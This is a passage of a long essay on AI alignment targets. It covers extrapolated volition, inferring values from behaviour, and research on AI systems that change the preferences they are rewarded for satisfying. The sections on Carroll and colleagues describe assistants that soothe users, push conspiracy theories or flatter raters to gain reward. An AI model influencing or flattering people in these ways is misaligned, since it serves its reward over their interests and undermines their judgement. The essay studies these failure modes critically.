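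A machine could not work out whose wishes to include without first consulting some starting group. Suppose one machine starts with all living humans, who decide on reflection that only humans should have a say. Another starts with every creature that can feel, and they decide that all such creatures should have a say. Each group approves of its own membership, but neither approval is evidence against the other. Yudkowsky accepted that handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision", and that different starting points might lead to different stable outcomes.

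Humans could vote to include chimpanzees later, but the chimpanzees would have no vote. Some critics therefore want to count all sentient beings from the start. Yudkowsky also admitted that an 80% majority of selfish people might vote to exclude the other 20%, or to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He wouldn't add a bill of rights to prevent this, because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might well have said no, partly for bad reasons.

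Bostrom discussed the proposal at length in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an example of *indirect normativity*, which means giving a machine a way to find the right values instead of a list of them. He noted that the starting set might include future people, animals or digital minds. One option was to start with living adults and add others only if the machine predicted that those adults would want to. He also considered telling the machine to do whatever is morally right, or to do what humankind would want if that is morally permissible. Either instruction could rule out the vote for torture, but only if there are moral truths for the machine to find.

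### What Yudkowsky came to think of it

Yudkowsky wrote "this essay is already obsolete" because he had confused a procedure for asking people what world they want with a description of a pleasant world to live in. His rules about how much agreement the machine needs belonged to the description. He feared that if they were built into the procedure, people might never agree enough to replace them. People sometimes say, wrongly, that he considered the whole proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it.

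Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopedia article he edited, presents his later position. It still describes the proposal as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence, but only for people who are extremely confident that they can make a machine pursue a very complicated goal. It recommends that the first advanced machine carry out a limited task instead. Everyone involved might then be able to agree in advance to try extrapolated volition with the second.

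The article also plays down the danger that people's wishes won't cohere. It says that if people agree about not being killed but disagree about pizza toppings, the machine should keep them alive and not interfere with toppings. If they seem to agree about nothing, the programmers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate people's wishes. This is sensible for trivial disagreements. But *time to think about asi constitutions*, a forum post, describes the assumptions about convergence and coherence as rather strong. Programmers who keep adjusting the method until agreement appears may also end up choosing the answer themselves.

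In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky conceded a more specific problem to Thomas Cederborg. Bostrom had suggested settling disagreements between moral theories by a kind of parliamentary bargaining. If the bargaining fails, a lottery picks one member to decide everything. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that the hell they would create is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If nothing at all is worth 0, an ordinary person can expect the lottery to be worth at most

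(0.99 × 1) − (0.01 × 100) = −0.01

Everyone else would then do slightly better by giving the 1% all the resources in return for a promise to hurt nobody. Yudkowsky agreed that this was enough reason not to start from the lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably clever enough to carry out the proposal.

### Everyone's wants, including the robot's

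If counting only humans' preferences seems arbitrary, a machine could try to satisfy the idealised preferences of every agent impartially. Carlsmith, who doubted that idealised preferences have much authority even over one person, has also considered what happens if we try to satisfy everyone's.

Carlsmith first explains why it is tempting. Suppose a helper believes that pleasure is what is good for people. She can give Bob and Sally five units of it each, or give Sally nine and Bob none. She chooses the equal split because its total is higher. But Bob cares mostly about Sally's pleasure, so both of them would have preferred the second option, and would still prefer it after any amount of reflection. Similarly, Carlsmith would be annoyed if someone gave him a luxury cruise when they could have raised the chance of a wonderful future for humanity by 5%. Both helpers are kind, but they act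 on their own view of what is good for people.

This is more troubling for anyone who thinks things are valuable only in relation to what somebody wants. On that view, the helper can't say she has discovered what is really good for Bob. She can only set her own idealised wants against his.

The helper could simply satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this at first. If a man far away desperately wants a box to contain an even number of tennis balls, and will never learn whether it does, Carlsmith would gladly add a ball. He would also make a few paperclips for Clippy, at least if Clippy consciously hoped for them. His sympathy fades if Clippy is a factory that turns metal into paperclips and feels nothing. But if preferences are what matter, it is hard to see why feelings should be required, and if they aren't, we may have to count the "preferences"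 of companies, thermostats and forest fires.

The problem gets worse if merely possible agents count too. An imaginary Clippy that wants paperclips would want them whether or not anyone built it. For every way of ranking possible worlds, there is a possible agent with that ranking, and nobody could satisfy them all. Counting only agents who exist avoids this, but it gives power to anyone who can make more of them. Carlsmith imagines a machine that creates agent after agent, each with randomly chosen wants, while the impartial helper keeps rearranging the world to suit the newest ones.

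In the case he finds hardest to accept, sadists spread across the universe want somebody to suffer in a particular patch of desert. They will never see it or learn what happens there. If the victim's wish not to suffer has strength 1,000 and each sadist's wish has strength 1, then 1,001 sadists outweigh her. The helper gave up her own theory of what is good for people to stop imposing her will on them. If she refused to count sadistic wants, as Harsanyi did, she would be imposing it again.

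Carlsmith prefers, with some reluctance, to admit that helpers have a view about which lives are worth promoting. He compares them to the American folk hero Johnny Appleseed, handing out apple trees to farmers, some of whom would rather have cherries. A helper can still largely give people what they want on their own terms. This seems right, but it leaves a machine's builders without a neutral starting point, because they have to decide which agents count and which wants to refuse.

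### From behaviour to wants

Even if builders had settled all this, they would need a way to find out what people want now before predicting what those people would want later. In *value learning*, a machine infers what people value from their behaviour or other evidence and acts on the result.

In reinforcement learning, programmers give a machine a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each action or outcome, and the machine learns to behave in ways that score highly. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

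*What is ambitious value learning?*, a 2018 post by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, is about a machine that learns what people care about well enough to do better for them than they do for themselves. Copying their behaviour isn't enough for this, because a machine that copied Ana would just play her game for her. To improve her evenings, it has to identify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

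The earliest methods assumed that people make none. Later ones mostly assume *noisy rationality*, which means that people sometimes choose the worse option but do so less often when it is much worse. Suppose Ana plays her game on 80 evenings out of 100 and composes on the other 20. On the usual version of the assumption, the gap between the two rewards is the logarithm of the ratio of the choices:

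reward for gaming − reward for composing = ln(80/20) ≈ 1.4

So the machine concludes that she prefers the game. But people forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation, often in the same way every time. A machine that assumes noisy rationality, in which mistakes are random, will treat a mistake that someone makes every night as what she wants.

### The same log, opposite wants

A machine trying to learn Ana's weaknesses and her wants together couldn't tell them apart by observing her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

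They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns what she wants into what she does and contains all her good sense and all her biases. Her *policy* *π* is what she would do in every possible situation. A pair fits her if

*p*(*R*) = *π*

Now define an opposite planner, −*p*, which does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Give it the opposite reward function and the two reversals cancel:

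(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*) = *π*

Someone who sensibly pursues what she wants therefore behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always gets it wrong. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the machine knows what she would do in every situation.

Other pairs also fit her behaviour. She may want nothing and have a planner that produces this behaviour anyway. Or she may be perfectly rational, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else, which would mean she has never made a mistake.

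When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning a pair into its opposite takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple. The pairs in which she wants nothing or never errs are among the simplest of all, because a program can construct them from her policy with a few short instructions. This holds except in rather contrived programming languages, where those instructions would be long.

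They also argue, but do not prove, that the pair most of us would consider reasonable is more complicated than these. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of a person would have to include the size of every such bias, and different cultures would disagree about some of them.

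The log of Ana's evenings gives a small example. Suppose the game is always ready to play, while composing means clearing the piano and finding her notes. Let *d* be how much more she wants the game than composing, and let *b* be the extra pull of whatever is easier to start. The log tells us only that

*d* + *b* = 1.4

| How we assume she chooses | What she then wants | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
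| Noisily, by what she wants (*b* = 0) | the game, by 1.4 | keep the game ready |
| Weak-willed, with a pull of 2.4 towards ease | composing, by 1.0 | put the game away |
| By ease alone (*b* = 1.4) | neither more than the other | it makes no difference |
| Perversely, against what she wants | composing, by 1.4 | put the game away |

"She loves the game" and "she is weak-willed" predict exactly the same evenings. Observing a hundred more evenings would give a more precise estimate of the 1.4, but it wouldn't show how much of it to attribute to each explanation.

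Suppose we now leave the piano open and pack the game away, and she composes on 80 evenings out of 100. Then *d* − *b* = −1.4, and the two equations together give *d* = 0 and *b* = 1.4. This would mean that she has no preference between the activities and ease decides, but it assumes that ease is a force acting on her. If an effortless evening is one of the things she wants, she is right to do whatever is ready, and the machine has wrongly treated a preference as a weakness. Frankfurt would ask whether she identifies with the pull of ease, which the 200 evenings don't show.

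### Asking her, or looking inside

If Ana told the machine that she would rather compose, it still couldn't be sure that she meant it, because what she says is also part of her policy, and someone who wanted to seem cultured would say the same. To believe her, the machine has to assume that what people say about their lives is better evidence of what they want than how they live.

A commenter on Shah's post suggested a machine that makes this assumption. It would ask people how they want their lives to go while they work out their values, then learn those values only from lives of that kind. Shah replied that this treats people as possibly mistaken about everything except how they want their lives to go, and they may be mistaken about that too. The commenter agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go.

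Looking inside a person's head may help more. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who holds three kings and two tens. Her opponent can beat this only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites, but calling makes sense under either one, given what she believes in each case.

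If she were a computer program, we could read the code. A step that estimates the odds from the cards would suggest she wants money, and one that studies her opponent's behaviour would suggest she wants romance. But this works only if the label "cards" in the program refers to the actual cards. Brain cells don't have labels, so we would need to interpret them before we could use them to work out what she wants.

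Yudkowsky's procedure has the same problem in its first clause. To work out what Fred would choose if he knew more, the machine must first decide that he wants the diamond and is wrong about which box holds it. If he just likes box A, learning where the diamond is won't change his choice. A complete record of his brain would contain far more evidence than a list of his choices, but the machine would still have to identify which parts were desires and which were beliefs or errors.

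### Mistakes by whose standard

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. They call the missing assumptions *normative*. If we say that Ana plays because she is weak-willed, we have already assumed that her wish to compose has more authority than her wish to play. So an assumption about which of her actions are errors is also an assumption about which of her preferences are real.

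The economists who measured social media use made this kind of assumption when they favored what a person wants while planning her day over what she wants while scrolling.

People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. A machine could try to learn those assumptions by copying people's judgements about mistakes. But the true-self experiments suggest that people tend to treat the wants they approve of as the real ones, so a machine that copied their judgements might help Larry or try to cure him, depending on whose it copied.

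A weaker assumption may be enough for ordinary purposes. One method that Armstrong and Mindermann consider promising starts by assuming that people are noisily rational, then adjusts the planner to fit behaviour that is systematically worse. This rules out an Ana who always does what she wants least, and few people would object. It helps much less in choosing between an Ana who loves her game and one who is a little weak-willed, because both are close to rational.

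### Letting people's meta-preferences decide

In 2019 Armstrong set out a research agenda for drawing some of the missing assumptions from the person's own mind. People often imagine two situations and judge one of them better. Armstrong proposed treating each of these judgements as a fragment of a preference, covering only the situations the person had in mind. The fragments will often conflict. The machine would combine them into a single scoring rule for outcomes, using the person's meta-preferences to help decide how much each fragment should count and how to resolve the conflicts. Armstrong wanted a result good enough to act on, and didn't claim there was one true answer.

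This lets Ana's second-order wish count without automatically winning. Suppose the machine measures her desire for the game at 8 and her desire to compose at 5, then multiplies the 5 by *m* because she wishes composing moved her more. Composing wins only if *m* is above 1.6, but the machine can't tell from the wish itself whether *m* should be 1.2 or 3. She might have a further preference about how much her wishes about herself should count, but then the machine would need to know how much weight to give that preference. Watson raised this difficulty about Frankfurt's hierarchy in 1975. A machine also has to stop somewhere, and in practice it would stop at a default its designers chose.

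Meta-preferences are also hard to measure. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. A person may give more weight to her wish to compose if she has just heard about self-discipline than if she has just heard about the importance of rest. The machine could ask which order she would prefer, but her answer could also depend on what she heard first.

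As of 2026, nobody appears to have shown the full procedure working on a real person. In a common and much simpler way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward function on the assumption that the better an answer is, the more often people choose it. This again assumes noisy rationality, under which a mistake people make consistently counts as what they want.

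The agenda might still work well for someone whose meta-preferences are fairly settled and really her own, but it has no special protection against edit F. A machine that arrived the next morning could easily combine Ana's preferences, because they would no longer conflict.

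## From 2019: machines that change the preferences they serve

A machine that arrived just after edit F could easily satisfy Ana, but it could also have made the edit itself. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a system built to satisfy people's future preferences will tend to change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a system scores higher when people want what it can easily supply, and it can affect what they want, then training it to score higher favours behaviour that makes them want those things.

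Russell later helped to express the warning mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. The assistant has to decide whether to follow her earlier request or her later one. So far this is the young Russian's problem on a smaller scale.

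Now suppose the assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, she stops worrying, and she ends up sincerely content with her burgers. Alice then approves of everything the assistant did, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

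### Bob and the conspiracy theories

AI researchers usually describe a system like this with a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the system, the probability of each next state given the present state and the action, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ (theta) for the person's state of mind. It covers anything that affects how she rates what happens, so it includes moods and beliefs as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*_θ, and the system's action can now change both the world and the person:

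(present state, present θ, action) → probabilities of (next state, next θ)

If one policy is best under every reward function, the system should presumably follow it. If no policy is, the case is *normatively ambiguous*, and somebody has to choose which reward function to use in judging what the system does.

In their main example, an AI system either shows Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing at each step. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to normal. The original Bob never wants to see this material, even if he became a believer, while the altered Bob always wants to see it, even if he stopped believing. Each step of influence scores −100 by his original values and +100 by his altered ones.

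Suppose the system adds up Bob's rewards as he feels them at the time. The original Bob judges the first step and the altered Bob judges every later one. Over *H* steps, constant influence is worth

−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200

This comes to −100 over one step, 0 over two and 100 over three. Leaving Bob alone for three steps yields far less than 100, so influencing him yields more from the third step onwards. In Pettigrew's method, the original Bob's preferences could still count for something in the later steps, but here they stop counting as soon as the system has changed him.

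The result doesn't depend much on the numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about simple cases in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't go back after a change. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average the system could achieve without it, then over a long enough period the change produces a higher total reward. This is true however strongly the original self objects, because it objects only for a limited time, while the altered self's satisfaction keeps accumulating.

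Someone could accept this and say that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Heathwood says something similar about the billionaire's pill. But this defence assumes that we can add up how well a life goes at each moment, and that 100 for the original Bob is the same amount as 100 for the altered one. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

A defender of summing might also reply that the original Bob should have rated becoming a conspiracy theorist much lower than −100 if it is so bad and would last for years. But if he is allowed to change his rating to −1,000 to win, the altered Bob can change his to 1,000, and influence again breaks even after two steps. The original Bob could then say −10,000, and neither would have any reason to stop.

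### Eight things a machine could reward

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, several of which roughly match current ways of training AI systems. They test the objectives on Bob and a few other imaginary people, including Derek, a reluctant poet adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but if he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

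| Objective | What the system rewards | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each step, as the person rates it at that step | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist if there are at least three steps |
| Final | Every step, as the person rates it at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so it favours influencing Bob even with only one step |
| Initial | Every step, by the person's values at the start | Fixes early mistakes in place, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
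| Natural shifts | Each step, by the values the person would have had by then without the system | Gives up on helping values develop better than they otherwise would, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time reward, but only if values develop exactly as they would have without the system | Often leaves the system with little or nothing it may do |
| Myopic | Only the next step, as the person rates it now | Can still choose harmful influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
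| Privileged | Every step, by one set of values chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose the values, and serving them can still change the person |
| Unanimous (ParetoUD) | Only policies that no possible version of the person rates below doing nothing, with no gain for one version left that would cost the others nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

Under the initial objective, a system can still have a reason to change a person's wants, even though it gets no credit for satisfying the later ones. The only way to satisfy Derek's present ambition is to make him a poet, which turns him into someone who dislikes being one. He then rates his life at −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original ambition.

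The initial objective can also produce a small-scale version of *value lock-in*, which means fixing one set of values so firmly that a later self can't revise it. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants. If he recovers, the system influences him back into believing. Asking him again periodically may not help, because as long as he believes, he will ask for the same thing. A therapy chatbot could do this to a patient who starts out approving of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, by continuing to encourage them when he might otherwise have come to question them.

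The final objective has the opposite fault, since the system can do anything to a person as long as she approves afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots resembles this. People compare answers after reading them, so an answer can win by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The match is rough, and they say it depends on simplifying assumptions, but it shows a weakness in asking people for approval after they have already been affected.

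Another idea is to stop the system from planning far ahead. A system that plans only five steps ahead can't learn a manipulation that takes ten, and it won't accept less reward now to make the user easier to please next month. But a system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click today and makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. Planning further ahead gives the system a reason to avoid clickbait, which is one reason YouTube explored longer planning periods. No planning period is safe for every kind of influence, because a longer one lets the system account for some harms but makes other manipulations worthwhile.

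### When every version has a veto

The last objective in the table is the authors' own attempt to avoid choosing between selves. A policy passes if, for every θ that the person could reach,

expected reward by *R*_θ under the policy ≥ expected reward by *R*_θ if the system does nothing

This still allows influence, as long as no version of the person objects. For Bob, though, only inaction passes, because the original Bob would object to anything else. The authors accept that this will happen often, and say that if nothing useful passes, developers should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system.

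The rule gets stricter as machines get better at changing people. Suppose a machine offers Ana edit E2, the stronger desire to compose that she has long wished for. The present Ana prefers a life of composing, and so would Ana after E2. But the machine could also have made edit F, which would produce an Ana who loves only her game and rates composing at 1 and gaming at 9. If Ana would otherwise have spent her evenings on the game, this other Ana vetoes E2, although she doesn't exist and nobody plans to create her. If values were fully editable, almost anything a machine could do for Ana, even curing her of an illness, would be opposed by some version of her that it could create, so in a plastic utopia the rule would let machines do almost nothing for anyone.

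The unanimous objective can also be too permissive, as one of the paper's examples shows. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one short of his target. An AI system could make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. The objective favours this because each version of Charlie, judging by his own target, would rather drink two units than one.

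But Charlie rated his life at −1 before the system intervened, and he rates it at −5 now that he is anxious and drinks two units. The paper says its rule guarantees no harm to any self, but this is true only in the sense that every self prefers the result by its own standards. The anxious Charlie does prefer two units to one, but nobody has asked him whether he would rather not be anxious.

That question is about which wants to have, and it can't be stated directly in the model. Each reward function rates actions and states of the world, so a preference about being influenced can appear only indirectly, in the ratings of the actions that influence the person. Carroll and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest letting reward functions rate changes from one state of mind to another, which would bring second-order desires into the model. That alone wouldn't settle Bob's case, because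 the altered Bob could rate his own conversion highly.

### The same numbers, with a different story

Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energetic and wants it to nudge her, even when she is tired and won't want it to.

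Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob. Nudging is a loss of 100 by the tired Diana's values and a gain of 100 by the energetic Diana's, and if the trainer stops, she goes back to being tired. Many people will think that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone. But any general rule based only on the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike, so if those judgements are right, it gets at least one case wrong.

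The paper concludes that it may not be possible to identify the right answer, if there is one, from the structure alone. This difficulty goes beyond the one Armstrong and Mindermann found in inferring wants from behaviour, because here the machine already knows every reward function the person could have.

A critic could say that the model leaves out what makes the two cases different. Perhaps Diana bought the trainer because she wanted somebody to push her, while Bob only opened an app. The paper grants that a fuller description might separate the cases, but doubts that anyone could express everything relevant as rewards for a system that deals with every part of a person's life. This seems right, and even a fuller description would leave open the moral question of whether Diana's asking for the trainer in advance counts for more than her complaining at the time.

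The examples prove that each of the eight objectives goes wrong somewhere, but not how often, since the people and numbers in them are invented. Whichever objective is used, choosing it and deciding which influence to allow are still moral judgements. The paper argues that the situation isn't hopeless, though, because people often do an acceptable job of helping friends whose wants are changing, without a theory of how to do it.

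### Influence on real platforms

Experiments on real platforms provide some evidence that software affects more than what people click on. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects several. In one, involving 689,003 Facebook users, changes to people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed in their own posts, although nobody tried to persuade them of anything. In another, researchers randomly chose some people to give up Facebook for a while before the 2018 American elections. Those people followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

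Neither experiment is close to Bob's case. The first included nearly 700,000 people, enough to detect a tiny effect, so the number of participants tells us little about how large the shift was. The researchers also changed the feeds deliberately, so the study can't show that a system would discover such influence on its own because it was rewarded for doing so. In the second, people who gave up Facebook lost friends' posts and arguments with strangers as well as the algorithm that ranks them, so the study can't isolate the algorithm's effect. Both studies measured moods, habits and opinions rather than what people most wanted from their lives.

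The evidence about how the machines behave fits the theory more closely. Chatbots sometimes tell people what they want to hear, and recommendation systems promote clickbait. Carroll and colleagues describe both as consistent with their model's predictions. That is fair, but neither shows that training produced a lasting change in anyone's values, since a chatbot can win approval by flattering a person's existing opinions without changing them.

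Some influence also affects many people without obviously harming any one of them. According to Kanwal and Tran, generative AI tools for creative work improved individuals' performance but reduced the diversity of what people produced collectively. If Ana composed with such a tool, she might write better music that sounded more like everybody else's, and her idea of good music might change to match. She might be delighted, and a reward function based only on her preferences wouldn't register any loss.

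### Legitimate and illegitimate change

If no rule for choosing between a person's earlier and later values works in every case, we could instead judge the process that changed them. Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, begins by arguing that people's values really do change. Someone may replace a value, as when a meat-eater becomes a vegetarian because she has changed her mind about the moral standing of animals. She may add a value, such as compassion, while still caring about courage. Or she may refine one, as when someone who thought honesty only meant not saying false things decides it also rules out misleading people with true ones.

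Ammann rejects the view that only shallow values change, which would let a machine serve the deep, fixed ones and ignore the rest. On that view, a man who comes to love poetry has only found a new way to get pleasure, just as someone who learns that the yellow box has no chocolates in it loses interest in the box but likes chocolate as much as ever. Ammann answers that people keep encountering things they have never considered, and that it is very unrealistic to suppose that everyone already holds a hidden attitude towards each of them. Her answer is convincing about detailed values, such as what someone thinks about a new technology. It may not rule out a few very general ones, but a value as general as pleasure wouldn't help a machine decide between Ana's game and her piano.

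A workshop paper from the same year, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues from this view that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy here depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new values are good. A man may gradually teach himself to love jazz, like Callard's music student, while a woman may come to love it because her cult uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. He could have slowed down, changed direction or stopped at any point, but the cult made this very hard for her.

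This test depends largely on whether a person can steer a change while it is happening. That adds to the historical tests that Christman and Mele proposed, which mostly assess a desire in retrospect. The test also counts against sudden edits. If edit E2 takes effect instantly, Ana can agree to it beforehand and perhaps reverse it later, but she can't change her mind partway through. A careful technician would strengthen the desire slowly and let her stop.

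However, going slowly isn't enough. The patient technician could ask Ana's permission at every step, and she could keep giving it after the first fifth of the change. Being able to stop protects her only if the process doesn't also remove her wish to stop.

The test also gives no definite answer in many ordinary cases. Suppose someone with no interest in jazz sees a recommended video about it, then hundreds more, and within weeks is going to concerts. Nobody forced him, but he never set out to love jazz, and the company that chose the videos was trying to keep him watching. Children's cases are similarly unclear, because parents and teachers constantly steer changes that the children couldn't steer themselves.

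The duty not to prevent legitimate changes is easier to overlook. An assistant with a perfect model of a man's tastes might choose all his hobbies to suit them, and he would never discover the one that would have changed him. Schools that measure learning by grades can make pupils less likely to notice the curiosity and wisdom that grades leave out, and an AI system that aimed only at grades would strengthen this effect. Both examples are good arguments against the initial objective in Carroll and colleagues' table, even when the person's initial values are decent.

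A strict version of the view that only the process of changing preferences matters would forbid anyone to press a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful. Some people will think the rule exists to prevent this, because whoever could press that button could also change people's wants in other ways. Others will think that saving a few million lives matters more than the right to change one's mind at one's own pace.

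### The standards of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role rather than aim to match a person's preferences. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that it is unclear what matching those preferences would mean once they change or conflict. Under the paper's proposal, a tool for one narrow task would follow the standards of that task, and a general assistant would try to be a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate and agree on those standards.

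This makes some cases simpler. We can think that a good assistant wouldn't quietly talk Alice out of caring about her health without settling whether the earlier or the later Alice is the real one. The standards for a personal trainer could permit nudges that the standards for a news feed forbid, which would separate Diana's case from Bob's, a distinction we couldn't make with the mathematics. If editing minds became a profession, its standards would presumably forbid technicians from working on people while they slept.

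But much of the difficulty remains in deciding what a good assistant does. When Alice asks for the burger, a good assistant might order it, remind her of what she said before, or refuse because she had told it to. People who agree that it shouldn't manipulate her could still disagree about each of these. Under the proposal they would negotiate, but it doesn't specify what they should agree on. A standard of helping people on their own terms would again raise the question of which terms are Alice's.

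Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recommend ways of representing preferences that don't require every pair of options to be ranked. This suits Ana's case, because her two fully informed advisers disagreed. But a machine would still need a rule for when it couldn't rank her options. An obvious candidate is to leave her alone until she decides. That rule depends on her deciding without the machine's help, which is less likely if she talks to it every day.

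### Five limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran agree with Carroll and colleagues that the model should include preferences, but they object that following the unanimity rule would usually mean doing nothing. They think that AI systems can't avoid influencing people and that not all influence is bad. They propose that a system try to improve a person's true well-being, which it can only estimate, within five limits on how it may change her.

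*Inner coherence* limits how much conflict the system may create between her momentary wants, goals, commitments and values. *Reflective endorsement* limits how much she may regret the outcome at the end. *Epistemic integrity* forbids the system to reduce the accuracy of the factual beliefs her preferences depend on. *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast the system may shift her preferences. *Empowerment under uncertainty* requires the system to preserve her options when her preferences are unclear.

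Edit F easily meets the first three conditions. It ends the conflict between Ana's wants, she approves of it afterwards, and it doesn't require her to believe anything false. Only the conditions of bounded influence and empowerment could rule out the technician's edit, and Kanwal and Tran give no formula for empowerment.

They do give one for bounded influence. Let *D*(*t*) be the distance at time *t* between the preferences the person is expected to have with the system and those she would be expected to have under some baseline, such as a life without it. The system must then satisfy

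*D*(0) + *D*(1) + … + *D*(*T*) ≤ *B*, and *D*(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every *t*

where *B* is a total budget and *δ* is a limit at each step. Kanwal and Tran describe *δ* as a limit on speed, but the formula limits how far she is from the baseline at each moment, however slowly she got there.

This difference determines whether the patient technician is stopped. Edit F lowers Ana's rating of composing minus her rating of gaming from 2 to −8, a shift of ten points. Suppose he spreads this evenly over ten years, her ratings wouldn't otherwise have changed, and *δ* is 3. A true speed limit of three points a year would never stop him, because he moves her one point each year. The limit as written stops him after the third year.

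The limit would also stop a slow change that Ana wanted. If she had asked to care more about composing and the machine moved her four points in that direction over four years, the limit would halt the change at the same distance. The formula can also miss large changes because it compares averages. A system equally likely to turn Ana into a fanatical composer or a fanatical gamer could leave her expected preferences unchanged, so the formula would measure no influence.

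These gaps can probably be repaired. The undefined terms are a bigger problem, which Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. They don't specify how to divide a person's preferences into layers, how to measure conflict, regret or distance, how large the limits should be, or which baseline to use. They call the five limits meta-preferences, but the designers would set them. A person who longs for their preferences to change suddenly and completely also has a meta-preference, and bounded influence would override it.

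The choice of baseline matters most. For a teaching system, they suggest, the right baseline might be what a human tutor would have done, since a good teacher changes a pupil's interests. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention gives the wrong answer when people's existing wants come from addiction or discrimination. The formula gives the same distance for edit E2 whether Ana's love of her game is an addiction or only a hobby that she feels a little guilty about, but the edit might restore her agency in the first case and would move her away from a life that was already hers in the second.

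## Who may decide which version of us is enacted

Whoever sets the limits and the baseline for such a system has some power over what everyone else will come to want. The literary scholar and novelist C. S. Lewis warned about this kind of power in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), as did the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). Both wrote before anyone could build the system.

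### Designers and the people they design

Lewis argued that humanity's so-called power over nature is the power of some people over others, with nature as their instrument. A generation that learned to shape its descendants' minds would have power over everyone who came later. Its descendants would have less power, because they would have to think with the minds it gave them. Lewis expected a small group, whom he called the Conditioners, to do the shaping.

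Lewis also asked what would guide the Conditioners. Most people judge by a morality they inherited, but the Conditioners would be deciding which morality to produce, so they couldn't treat any morality as binding on themselves. He concluded that only their impulses would guide them, and that these depend on things like heredity and digestion.

Lewis distinguished the Conditioners from parents and teachers, who have always shaped children too. Parents and teachers passed on standards they accepted themselves, as grown birds teach young ones to fly, whereas the Conditioners would treat people as a poultry keeper treats chickens. The technician resembles the Conditioners, since he can give Ana a love of her game without caring about games. But fanatics also live by what they teach, so sincerity isn't much protection.

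Lewis's claim about impulses is less convincing. Someone can stop believing that morality has any authority beyond human concerns and still care about strangers. Watson points out that a person judges each of her values by others she still holds, and this applies to a Conditioner too.

Lewis may also have overestimated how much control one generation can have. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that states and slavery would spread. While groups compete and customs drift, no generation really chooses the future. A machine that permanently enforced one generation's values could give that generation such control.

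Habermas worried about parents who choose their children's genes. A man whose parents pushed him into music can argue with them later and give it up, but he couldn't reject a gene in the same way. A man who learns that his parents designed him to be musical may no longer see himself as the sole author of his life. The relationship is also one-sided, because he can never do the same to them. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, because he thought we can presume the child would agree.

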